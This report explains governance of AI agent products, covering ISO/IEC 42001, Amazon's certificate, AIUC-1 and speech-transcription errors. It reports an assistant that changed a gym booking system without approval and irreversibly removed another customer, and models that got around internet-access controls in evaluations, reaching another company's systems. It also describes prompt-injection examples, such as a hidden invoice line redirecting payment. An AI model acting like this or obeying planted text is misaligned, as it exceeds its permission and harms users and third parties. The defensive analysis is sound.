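# Governance of AI agent products and how their risks differ from those of single-model services

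## Agents, pipelines and chat models, and how they are governed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a search engine, an email account or a database command. Companies sell agents that answer customers, write and run code, manage calendars and pay bills. They also sell older AI services that each do one job, such as turning speech into text or matching a face to a photograph. Many of the rules for AI were developed before agents were common.

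Governing an agent product requires working out which risks it has that a chatbot does not, which standard or law covers those risks, and which company has to deal with them. Four kinds of company are usually involved. The model maker trains the language model, the agent vendor builds a product around it, and the cloud provider runs the computing platform the product runs on. The customer, which European law usually calls the deployer, is the organisation that buys and uses the product.

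### One invoice, three products

Suppose a furniture supplier emails a small architecture firm an invoice for €4,800.

The firm's bookkeeper could paste the invoice into a chatbot, ask when payment is due and get a date back. The chatbot is a single-model service, a product that sends an input to one model and returns its output. Another example is a transcription service, which takes a recording and returns text. If the chatbot gives 30 June and the invoice says 13 June, the firm may pay late, but only if the bookkeeper relies on the answer without checking the invoice they pasted in.

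Or the firm could buy invoice-processing software. One model turns the scanned page into characters, and another picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. Ordinary software then checks that the lines add up to the total and writes the fields into the accounting system. This is a pipeline, a sequence of models and ordinary software in which each step works on the output of the step before. The designer sets the order in advance, and it is the same for every invoice. A mistake in one step carries into the next, so if the first model reads 4,800 as 4,300, every later step uses 4,300 unless the check on the total catches the error. The bookkeeper still looks at the record and releases the payment.

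An agent gets a broader instruction, such as "deal with supplier invoices". It opens the mailbox, reads the invoice, searches for the matching order and finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record, which is a well-known sign of invoice fraud. The next step isn't programmed, so the model may write to the supplier, leave the matter for the bookkeeper, or update the record and pay the new account.

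In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States drew much the same line in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The report describes generative AI as making content "intended for human use or action", and agentic AI as able to plan and act "without requiring human intervention". The second phrase is a little too strict. An agent that must ask the bookkeeper to approve each payment is still an agent, because the model picked the steps that led up to the request. It has a low autonomy level, which is a grade for how much an agent may do without a person's approval. A product's name also doesn't show whether it is an agent. A "chatbot" that can search the firm's mailbox whenever the model decides to has a tool, and is an agent in the sense used here.

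| | Single-model service: a chatbot answers a question | Pipeline: software extracts the fields | Agent: it reads the invoice and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system returns | Text | A filled-in record | A completed payment |
| What it can reach | Whatever the bookkeeper pastes in | The invoice, and one place to write the fields | Mailbox, accounting system, bank account |
| Who acts on the result | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper | The agent, unless a person must approve |
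| Undoing an error | Disregard the answer | Correct the field before paying | Ask the bank or the recipient; may be impossible |
| Companies that supply the parts | Often one | One or a few | Often four or more: model maker, agent vendor, cloud provider, owners of the tools |

These are typical products, and some don't fit neatly into one column. A company can set up a pipeline to pay bills with nobody watching, and a person can do something irreversible on a chatbot's bad advice. But a person always has to act on the chatbot's output before it has any effect outside the conversation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, one partner's summary of the May document, attributes the "significant security risks" of agents to their ability to act on their own across connected tools and data.

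ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval, to reserve classes further ahead than the system permitted. It also removed another customer, who was not the assistant's user, from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved this way of doing the task, and that the agent could not reverse the removal.

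### How many organisations use agents

Survey figures on agent use vary with who answers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. McKinsey collected 1,719 answers online from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted them by each country's share of world economic output. It defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to the definition above.

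McKinsey's respondents do not seem typical of businesses in general. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly use AI somewhere. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on a random sample with 9,251 responses collected in April and early May, found that only 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the share was 27.8%. The two results can both be right, because the Canadian question is narrower than McKinsey's and a business with 100 employees is far smaller than one with a billion dollars in revenue. McKinsey's 40% is best read as a figure for large companies that are already interested in AI.

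Statistics Canada has no separate figure for agents, but it does have figures for older services. Among businesses that used AI, about a fifth used speech or voice recognition and 14% used image or pattern recognition. An older British survey with a representative sample does cover agents, though its data are old for this technology. *AI Adoption Research*, based on 3,500 telephone interviews conducted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between February and May 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses.

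### Access tokens and prompt injection

The invoice agent needs an access token, a digital key that lets software act on an account, to do anything in the mailbox or at the bank. The token may let the agent only read one mail folder, or it may carry all the rights of the account's owner. Anyone who gets hold of a token can usually do what it permits, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in advice to small businesses on cloud services, recommends short-lived credentials and tells them not to store secrets in code repositories or configuration files. A chatbot that sees only pasted text needs no token for the firm's mailbox or bank.

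Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. A fraudster could send the architecture firm an invoice with a line of white type on a white background, invisible to the bookkeeper, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the record needs updating before payment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the application joins its developer's instructions and the outside content into one prompt. The model predicts what text should follow from the whole prompt, with no internal boundary between instructions and data.

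SQL injection is a similar-looking weakness in databases, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers learned to send the command and the data separately, and such attacks are now rare. David C argues that language models cannot be fixed this way and that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. This is a judgement about how the technology works, not a proof, and the post lists research that makes attacks harder, such as training models to put the developer's instructions first. Either way, a designer should assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input can do whatever the model's tools allow, and should set firm limits in ordinary software outside the model. For the architecture firm, that could mean a payment system that refuses any bank account the bookkeeper has not confirmed by telephone, whatever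 the agent requests.

David C also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. The rule is awkward for the invoice agent, whose job is to read mail from outsiders and then spend the firm's money. A vendor that followed it would have to split the product so that the part that reads mail cannot make payments.

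These problems are not unique to agents. The six agencies list prompt injection among the vulnerabilities that agents inherit from language models, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The planted line in the invoice could also fool the chatbot, which would then give a false answer about where to send the money. In a pipeline that uses a language model, it could put a wrong account number into the record, where the bookkeeper has a chance to catch it. The agent may have sent the money before anyone can catch the error.

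### Four instruments of governance

Rules for such products come in several kinds of document, and they differ in who writes them and in whether anyone has to obey.

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how well its products perform. The one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published jointly by two international standards bodies. Adopting it is voluntary. A company that wants to show that it complies hires an outside auditor, who issues a certificate with a scope listing the services, sites and activities it covers. An auditor of the invoice agent's vendor would check whether the vendor has a procedure for finding and recording risks such as a forged account number, but the certificate would not show that the agent handles forged account numbers well.

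A risk framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing risks, and following one does not earn a certificate. Government agencies, universities and industry groups write them, and the best known for AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 has much the same standing but concentrates on security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarizes it as advice to deploy agents in small steps and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. An architecture firm that let an agent pay invoices on the agent's first day would be going against this advice, but that alone would not break any rule.

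A shared responsibility model is a table or rule that divides duties between the provider of a service and its customer. Cloud providers usually write their own. It matters to a customer mainly because it shows what the provider does not intend to do. What either side can enforce depends on their contract.

Laws are made by legislatures and applied by courts, and they bind a company whether or not it has agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act is a prominent example written for AI, but older law on contracts, negligence and personal data also applies to these products. If the €4,800 went to a fraudster and the firm and the vendor could not agree on who should bear the loss, a court would decide under this older law. Voluntary documents can also become binding when a statute or a contract requires a company to follow them.

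### The original cloud rule

Shared responsibility models predate agents and come from cloud computing, in which a company rents computing power or software from a provider instead of running its own machines. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs the platform, while the customer protects whatever it puts on the platform.

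Where the line falls depends on what the customer rents. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sorts the possibilities into three:

- Rented machines (infrastructure as a service). The provider looks after the physical computers and the network equipment. The customer installs and updates the operating system, sets the network controls, and secures its applications and data.
- Managed platforms (platform as a service). The provider takes over the operating system as well. The customer remains responsible for the applications it builds and for its data.
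- Finished applications (software as a service), such as an email or accounting program that staff open in a browser. The provider manages everything except the customer's data, devices, accounts and identities.

If the architecture firm ran invoice software on a rented machine and failed to install a security update for the operating system, the firm would be responsible for any resulting break-in. If it used a finished application instead, the provider would have to install the update.

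Some duties fall on both the provider and the customer. AWS gives patching, configuration and staff training as examples, with Amazon and the customer each training their own employees. Other duties, such as backups, are easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a file that a customer deletes by accident, or that a criminal deletes after getting into the customer's account. Whether the file can be recovered depends on whether the provider makes backups or expects the customer to, how often they are made, and whether anyone has tested restoring one. The agency advises small businesses to choose services in which the provider does more of the work, but says that even then the customer cannot outsource the risk of losing its data.

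An agent fits this scheme badly. The AWS and Microsoft models both divide the work between two parties, while the invoice agent may depend on four or more companies, and neither model assigns responsibility for the steps that a language model chooses. Industry groups have since drawn up responsibility models for AI. Under the original rule, a payment that the agent made with a valid token would most naturally be the customer's responsibility, because accounts and permissions stay with the customer even when it buys a finished application, and the agent works on those accounts and the data behind them.

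## Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and what it covers

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The announcement, by AWS's Sara Duffer, named four services. Amazon Transcribe turns speech into text, and Amazon Textract reads text and form fields from scanned pages. Amazon Q Business answers employees' questions from their company's own documents. Amazon Bedrock lets customers build language models from several makers into their own products.

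A certificate holder must undergo a shorter audit every year, called a surveillance audit. *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil, February 2026) reports that AWS passed its first one in November 2025 with no findings, meaning the auditor found no requirement that AWS had failed to meet. Since the standard covers processes, Transcribe could have transcribed thousands of words incorrectly that year without causing a finding, as long as Amazon measured and handled the errors according to its procedures.

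### Whether the scope includes Amazon's agents

The scope of Amazon's certificate is hard to check from outside. A public AWS page, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, refers readers to the certificate for the list of services. Customers can get the certificate through AWS Artifact, the part of Amazon's management console that holds compliance documents. The scope of Amazon's certificate under Singapore's cloud security standard is easier to check, because EY CertifyPoint's *Scope for certificate 2021-041* (2024) lists the services and is on a Singapore government website.

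Public evidence suggests that Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's main platform for building and running agents, was still outside the AI certificate in the spring of 2026. It can't have been in the original scope as a finished product, because it only became generally available in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. In May 2026, AWS's *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* listed seven ISO standards that Amazon had judged the platform to be in line with, on subjects such as security, privacy and quality, but the list did not include ISO/IEC 42001.

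By 1 June 2026, AWS's list of services covered by its certificates under those seven standards included AgentCore, Nova Act (for agents that operate websites) and Quick Suite (a workplace product with agents). The list doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't show whether the AI certificate includes these products. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was announced as covered by AWS's certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but the announcement didn't mention the AI certificate.

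ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI could affect people, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not. Security certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001 are still useful for an agent platform because it may hold a customer's access tokens.

Bedrock was in the certificate's original scope, and AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* describes it as Amazon's primary service for building agents. A customer's agent might therefore use a model through a service the certificate covers but run on a platform it doesn't. Only the current certificate can confirm which products are covered, so a customer relying on it should download it and look for the product by name.

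The second surveillance audit would have been due around November 2026. As of early December 2026, the latest audit Amazon was known to have reported was the first, from November 2025, which it took three months to report. AWS launched Greenlight, a control meant to keep agents within set rules, in the first week of December 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*), so no audit from 2025 can have examined it.

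### How the standard works

The full text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an Indian edition identical to the international one. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and every certified organisation has to meet all of them:

- Clause 4: the organisation works out its role (it may develop AI, provide it, use it, or do several of these) and sets the boundaries of its management system.
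- Clause 5: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6: the organisation assesses its risks and plans what to do about them.
- Clause 7: it provides the staff, training and records that the plan needs.
- Clause 8: it carries out the plan, and repeats the assessments at set intervals or when it proposes significant changes.
- Clause 9: it monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management.
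- Clause 10: it corrects failures and looks for their causes.

Schellman, the firm that certified Amazon, compares this structure to that of ISO/IEC 27001, with the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting.

Most of the standard's substance is in clause 6. The organisation first decides which risks it would accept. It then estimates how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for itself, for individuals and for society. Next it chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as a rule, a review by a colleague or a technical limit. It compares its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A to check whether it has missed a necessary one. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each control it included or excluded. Finally, management approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts whatever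 risk is left.

The organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so, and it can add its own controls. It also decides how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can object that the reasoning is poor or that the organisation ignored its own criteria, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to apply.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | A record an auditor could ask to see |
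|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy and the date of its last review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | The procedure for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A list of the models, data and computers behind a service |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of how a service could harm people |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Test results and the sign-off for a release |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Notes on where the training data came from |
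| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for users and a plan for announcing incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | The approvals staff need before they use a system |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | The division of duties with a model maker |

The impact assessment is the part most specific to AI. It covers how deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out these assessments.

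Annex B describes how an organisation might put each control into practice, and it is far more detailed than Annex A. Its advice uses "should", while the controls use "shall". An organisation doesn't have to explain in its statement of applicability why it departed from the advice, so two certified companies can run the same control quite differently.

### The auditors and their rules

Certification starts with a two-stage audit. The auditor first checks the company's documents and readiness, then checks whether staff follow the documents. The usual cycle lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years, according to a listing for internal audits on AWS's marketplace. If Amazon follows this cycle, it would need to recertify by about November 2027.

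Auditors work from samples. For a transcription service, an auditor might ask for the risk assessment, pick one risk and find the matching control in the statement of applicability. The auditor might then ask an engineer for the test results behind the last release, and trace a customer complaint through to its correction. These audits are good at catching a company that wrote a procedure and never used it, but they are much less likely to catch a fault that the company's own tests missed.

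Schellman is a private firm that Amazon pays, as is normal for this kind of certification. The US ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for such certifiers. ISO (2025) published the additional rules for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, eight months after Amazon announced its certificate. Amazon's first audit therefore came before these rules were final, but its November 2025 surveillance audit came after.

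The final draft of these rules (ISO, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Certifiers must have insurance or an equivalent. They must also define the knowledge an audit team needs for the client's technical area, meaning the type of AI (such as image recognition or language processing) and what the client uses it for. A team that knows speech recognition may know little about tool permissions, so for an agent product it is worth asking who was on the team.

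The draft bases the length of an audit partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. A small vendor whose agent can spend its customers' money could get a short audit for that reason alone, though the draft also provides for adjustments.

### Two companies that sell agents

Some companies' certificates do name agents. The scope of A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a maker of office automation software, includes "AI Agent based automation products". The certificate also lists the departments involved, from engineering to procurement, and the outside language models the company uses through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's platforms. It runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 and gives the date and version of the statement of applicability, so a buyer knows which document to ask for.

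The same page carries a warning that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that products, processes or services are certified, whether or not they are in scope. A-LIGN also forbids the company to put the certification mark on its products. The common marketing phrase "certified service" is strictly speaking wrong, because the auditor certified the management system and not the services it covers.

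TraceLink (2026), which sells supply-chain software, announced its certificate in a June 2026 press release as validation of its AI governance as customers scale up "Agentic Business Processes". A press release like this can mention both the certificate and the agents without showing that the certificate covers the agents. Automation Anywhere's buyers can read the scope of its certificate, and TraceLink's customers should ask for the equivalent page of TraceLink's certificate.

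Automation Anywhere's use of Bedrock also shows how one agent can involve several certificates. AWS announced one that covers Bedrock, and Automation Anywhere has one for the products it builds partly on Bedrock. A bank that bought those products could get a third for its own use of them. Each certificate would rest on an audit of one organisation's processes, so all three could be issued without any auditor examining how the finished agent behaves in the bank.

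### Error rates and the customer's own system

Amazon tells its customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", but that its certificate may make their own certification easier. As is usual with cloud services, AWS's *New compliance guide available* (2026) leaves the customer to set the scope of its own management system, put controls in place and show an auditor that it meets the standard.

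The certificate also gives no error rate. Annex B suggests that a company set acceptable error rates and test against them, but the figures stay in the company's files unless it chooses to publish them. For an agent the missing number is more serious than for a chatbot, because an agent takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, made this point when he launched Greenlight. As Mzekandaba reported, Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

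0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

With 20 steps and a 1% error rate at each, the agent would finish without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99^20). This assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents sometimes detect and correct a mistake, which raises the success rate. Other mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be fixed by trying again. A buyer would want to know how often an agent makes errors and how serious they are, and would have to get those figures from the vendor or by running its own tests.

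### Adding an email tool to a service in scope

Suppose a vendor's certificate names a service that answers questions about documents. An architecture firm uses the service to search its contracts and letters. The vendor then adds a tool for sending email, so an architect can ask the service to look up when a roof's warranty expires and remind the contractor.

Before the change, a wrong date appeared on the architect's screen, but now the service can send it to the contractor. It can also send a confidential fee schedule that the model attached by mistake. A letter in the firm's files could also contain a planted instruction to forward other documents to a stranger. Amazon's classification of agents would put the service in "scope 2" if the architect had to approve each message and in "scope 3" if it could send messages unaided. The four scopes in this classification are unrelated to the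 scope of a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such grades, though it lists the level of automation among its sources of risk.

#### Impact assessment

The vendor has to repeat its risk and impact assessments when it proposes a significant change. The standard does not define "significant", but Annex B says a change in the level of automation may be a reason for an assessment, and adding a tool that acts on the outside world would almost certainly be such a change. The new assessment has to cover people the old one left out, such as the recipients of the emails and anyone named in an attachment. It also has to cover foreseeable misuse. Prompt injection has been publicly known for years, so an auditor could fairly find an assessment that omits it deficient.

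#### Life cycle

Annex A requires written specifications for "material enhancements" to an existing system. The vendor would have to specify, for example, whether the service may write to addresses outside the firm and whether it may attach files. The vendor then has to define tests and pass criteria. A sensible test would plant hidden instructions in 200 letters and count how many cause the service to send an unrequested email. The vendor decides whether three out of 200 is acceptable. It also needs a deployment plan and has to monitor the service after release.

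Annex B also suggests a plan for failures, such as returning to an earlier version or switching a feature off. Going back to last week's version would fix most problems with the old service. With the new one, it would stop further emails but would not recall those already sent. The vendor might therefore hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. This would be the vendor's own control, since Annex A has nothing so specific.

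#### Logging

The service must keep event logs at least while it is in use. Annex B mentions logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. A log with only these details might show that the architect asked a question at 10:04 and got an answer, but not the email. To reconstruct an incident, the vendor would also need a record of the recipient, the attachments, the documents the model had read beforehand and the approver's name.

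AWS distinguishes logs of what an agent did from logs of the prompt and reasoning that led to it, and recommends that regulated organisations keep both. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its choice, so it can't replace a record of the documents the model was given.

#### Intended use

An organisation that uses an AI system must keep to the intended uses in its documentation. If the vendor's instructions still describe a service that only answers questions, a certified customer that switches on the email tool is arguably in breach of this control. The vendor should therefore update the instructions along with the product, and explain how to override the tool and when a person has to check a message. The architecture firm, which has no certificate and no duty under the standard, would depend on the vendor writing clear instructions and on its own staff reading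 them.

#### Suppliers

The vendor has to divide responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. Before the change, the suppliers were mainly the model maker and the cloud provider. Now they also include the company that runs the email service, and someone has to be responsible for revoking the access token if the agent starts sending spam. Annex B advises a company to demand corrective action from a supplier whose component doesn't perform as intended. A large model maker may not comply with a small vendor's demand, and the vendor would then have to limit the tool or find another model.

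A careful vendor would do all of this before release, but another could release the tool in January without doing so and not face a surveillance audit until November. Even then, the auditor works from samples and might choose another product. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 has headings for special audits and extensions of scope, so a certifier can step in earlier, but only if it learns of the change.

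### A standard that does not mention agents

ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain the terms "AI agent" or "prompt injection". The AI-specific security threats it lists are data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), model stealing and model inversion (recovering training data from a model). Its "tooling resources" are algorithms, models and development software, and it does not mention an email account that a model can operate. No newer edition has filled this gap, and the European version published by the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), still uses the 2023 text.

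The usual reply is that the standard is technology-neutral. It applies to any AI system, its lists of threats are open-ended, and a company must deal with the risks it has, whatever they are called. The email example largely supports this, since every important question about the tool fell under one of the standard's controls. A standard that listed the agent risks known in 2023 might also have needed revision by now.

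But the reply depends on the company spotting the risk. The comparison with Annex A is meant to catch omissions, and it works well for subjects the annex covers. A vendor that forgot to record where its data came from would find five controls on data, but one that forgot to limit an access token, or to require approval before an irreversible action, could go through all 38 controls without finding one on either. An auditor who knows agents would probably ask about both, but one who doesn't could finish the checklist with no findings. Annex D of the standard also applies the term "technology-neutral" to management standards for other subjects, such as security, and contrasts them with the standard's own focus on AI.

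Amazon's publications give some support to each side. AWS's *AI lifecycle risk management* recommends threat modelling as a way to meet the standard's risk requirements. In threat modelling, designers work through how an attacker could misuse a system. Done properly for the email tool, it would reveal the planted letter. But AWS writes in its framework for agents that agents bring risks that existing control models "don't fully address". The framework includes a table that matches six areas of agent security to groups in Annex A, and three of the six labels are wrong. It calls A.4 impact assessment, A.5 policies and A.8 operation, but in the standard A.4 covers resources, A.5 covers impact assessment and A.8 covers information for interested parties. A company that copied the table into its statement of applicability would have to correct those three entries.

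The standard allows good governance of agents but does little to ensure it. A certificate that covers an agent shows that the vendor has a process in which someone should have asked about tokens and approvals. To check whether anyone did, a customer would need the statement of applicability and the impact assessment, which the vendor may refuse to share.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for agents, and its certification includes technical testing of the product as well as a review of the company's policies. For the email tool, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask to see the vendor's tests with planted letters, while an AIUC-1 tester would plant some letters and check what the agent sent.

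Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, calls AIUC-1 the world's first AI agent standard in a September 2026 post announcing that it has built the standard into its product. As a partner, Credo AI has a reason to praise the standard. It begins its case for independent checks with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in August. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached systems at another company, Hugging Face. A review of written procedures probably would not have predicted this. The incident also shows that testing an agent can itself cause harm if the test environment fails to contain it.

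The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind AIUC-1, also offers insurance for AI agents, which gives it mixed incentives. An insurer that covers an agent pays when the agent causes a loss, so it has good reason to want tests that find dangerous products. But it also earns money from the policies it sells, and more companies will buy them if the standard becomes popular and isn't too hard to pass. A buyer should ask who ran the tests, who paid for them and whether the insurer would bear a real share of the losses.

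Tests also go out of date, because a pass applies to the version tested and a vendor may switch to a new language model a month later. A management system handles this better because it requires the vendor to reassess after significant changes. A company could reasonably ask for both kinds of evidence before giving an agent access to its email. ISO also allows for product certificates, noting that certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42006 within wider schemes for AI products under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

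### AI Service Cards

Amazon also publishes AI Service Cards, documents about individual AI services that Duffer counts among the company's efforts to build trust in its AI. A card describes a service's intended uses, design, testing and limits, and how a customer can get better results. This is much closer to what a customer needs when choosing a product than the certificate is. For example, the certificate can show that Amazon has a process for managing Transcribe, but a law firm deciding whether to use the service can learn from a card that background noise or overlapping voices make the transcript worse.

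Such cards are one way to meet the Annex A control on information for users. Annex B suggests including the system's purpose, its accuracy, its need for human oversight and how to override it. For an agent, a useful card would also list the tools it can call, the permissions each tool needs and the actions that require approval.

Amazon writes the cards itself and chooses which tests to report. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may check that Amazon has a process for producing user information, but that does not mean the auditor repeats the measurements. Even an accurate figure applies only to material like Amazon's test data. A hospital that wants to know how often Transcribe mistranscribes its doctors' speech has to test the service on its own recordings.

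## Speech transcription: invented text and recorded voices

Hospitals and companies often use transcription as one step in producing a written record, such as meeting minutes or a medical note. Medical products called AI scribes transcribe an appointment and draft the note for the patient's file. A scribe's errors can do lasting harm because other people act on the record, even if the scribe follows a fixed sequence of steps and is therefore not an agent.

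### From the appointment to the medical note

Suppose an elderly woman sees her doctor, her daughter comes along, and an AI scribe runs on the doctor's phone.

The phone records the room. The woman speaks softly and sits far from the microphone, so the recording misses some of her words, and no later step can recover them. Nobody talks for two minutes while the doctor listens to her chest.

Software then separates the speakers. Amazon Transcribe does this by voice and labels them Speaker 0, Speaker 1 and so on. According to AWS's *Amazon Transcribe*, the service card for the May 2026 version, the software may do worse when voices are very similar or people often interrupt each other. A mother and daughter, for example, may well sound alike. If the daughter mentions her own penicillin allergy and the software attributes the remark to her mother, the allergy goes into the wrong person's file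 even though every word of the transcript is correct.

Next, the recogniser turns the sound into words. Transcribe estimates which pieces of text fit each moment of the audio, and a language model ranks the possible sentences. The card gives "wreck a nice beach" for "recognize speech" as an example of an error to avoid. Drug names are harder to transcribe. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic, reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient "reports no fun".

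A language model then condenses the transcript into a note. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this takes a different skill from transcription, because it requires judging what is clinically relevant and what the note can omit. The cardiology clinic once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described their cancer history.

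Finally, the doctor reads the draft, signs it and files it, and other doctors may rely on it for years.

Each step tends to tidy up the output of the one before, which can hide errors. "Plantenzorg" is easy to spot in a raw transcript because it makes no sense there. A summarising model might drop the word or replace it with a drug that fits the context, and the doctor would then see nothing odd. Transcribe also gives each word a time stamp and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the word is to be right, but a prose summary has no obvious place for either. The doctor therefore has to approve the summary with less evidence of where errors occurred than the raw transcript provides.

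AWS writes that Transcribe is not susceptible to prompt injection because it takes no text prompts. But the summarising model reads the transcript as part of its prompt, so a person in the room could speak an instruction aloud and Transcribe would accurately pass it on to that model.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate. A person writes down what the speakers said, and software compares this reference with the recogniser's transcript:

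word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with a wrong one, I the number it added, D the number it left out, and N the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the woman says "I have no allergy to penicillin". One recogniser writes "I have no allergies to penicillin" and another writes "I have an allergy to penicillin". Each gets one of the six words wrong, so both have an error rate of 1/6, or about 17%. The first error is harmless, but the second could keep her from getting a drug she needs.

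The measure is even worse at showing invented text. If the whole appointment runs to 1,000 words, a recogniser that mishears 20 of them has an error rate of 2%. Another might get every word right but add "She stopped taking her tablets in May because of nausea" during the two silent minutes. Those ten extra words give it an error rate of only 1%, so it looks like the better product. Readers can often correct a misheard word, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but nothing in the invented sentence would make them suspicious.

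If a recording contains no speech, N is zero and the formula gives no result. Researchers instead count how often the recogniser outputs any text, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) does.

### The 2023 tests of Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech recogniser, in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large outside test of how often it invents text. They cut recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds. They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the human one.

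The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics". The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful because they contained violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a web address.

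The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. Invented text was more likely in segments with a larger share of silence.

The 1.4% figure probably understates how often Whisper invented text at the time, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs. The figure is also out of date, since only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text when the team retested them in December 2023.

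They ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable inventions. The comparison favored those services, because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper had failed. But the same five researchers later examined October 2023 transcripts of a broader set of recordings and again found inventions only in Whisper's. That study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia.

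### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

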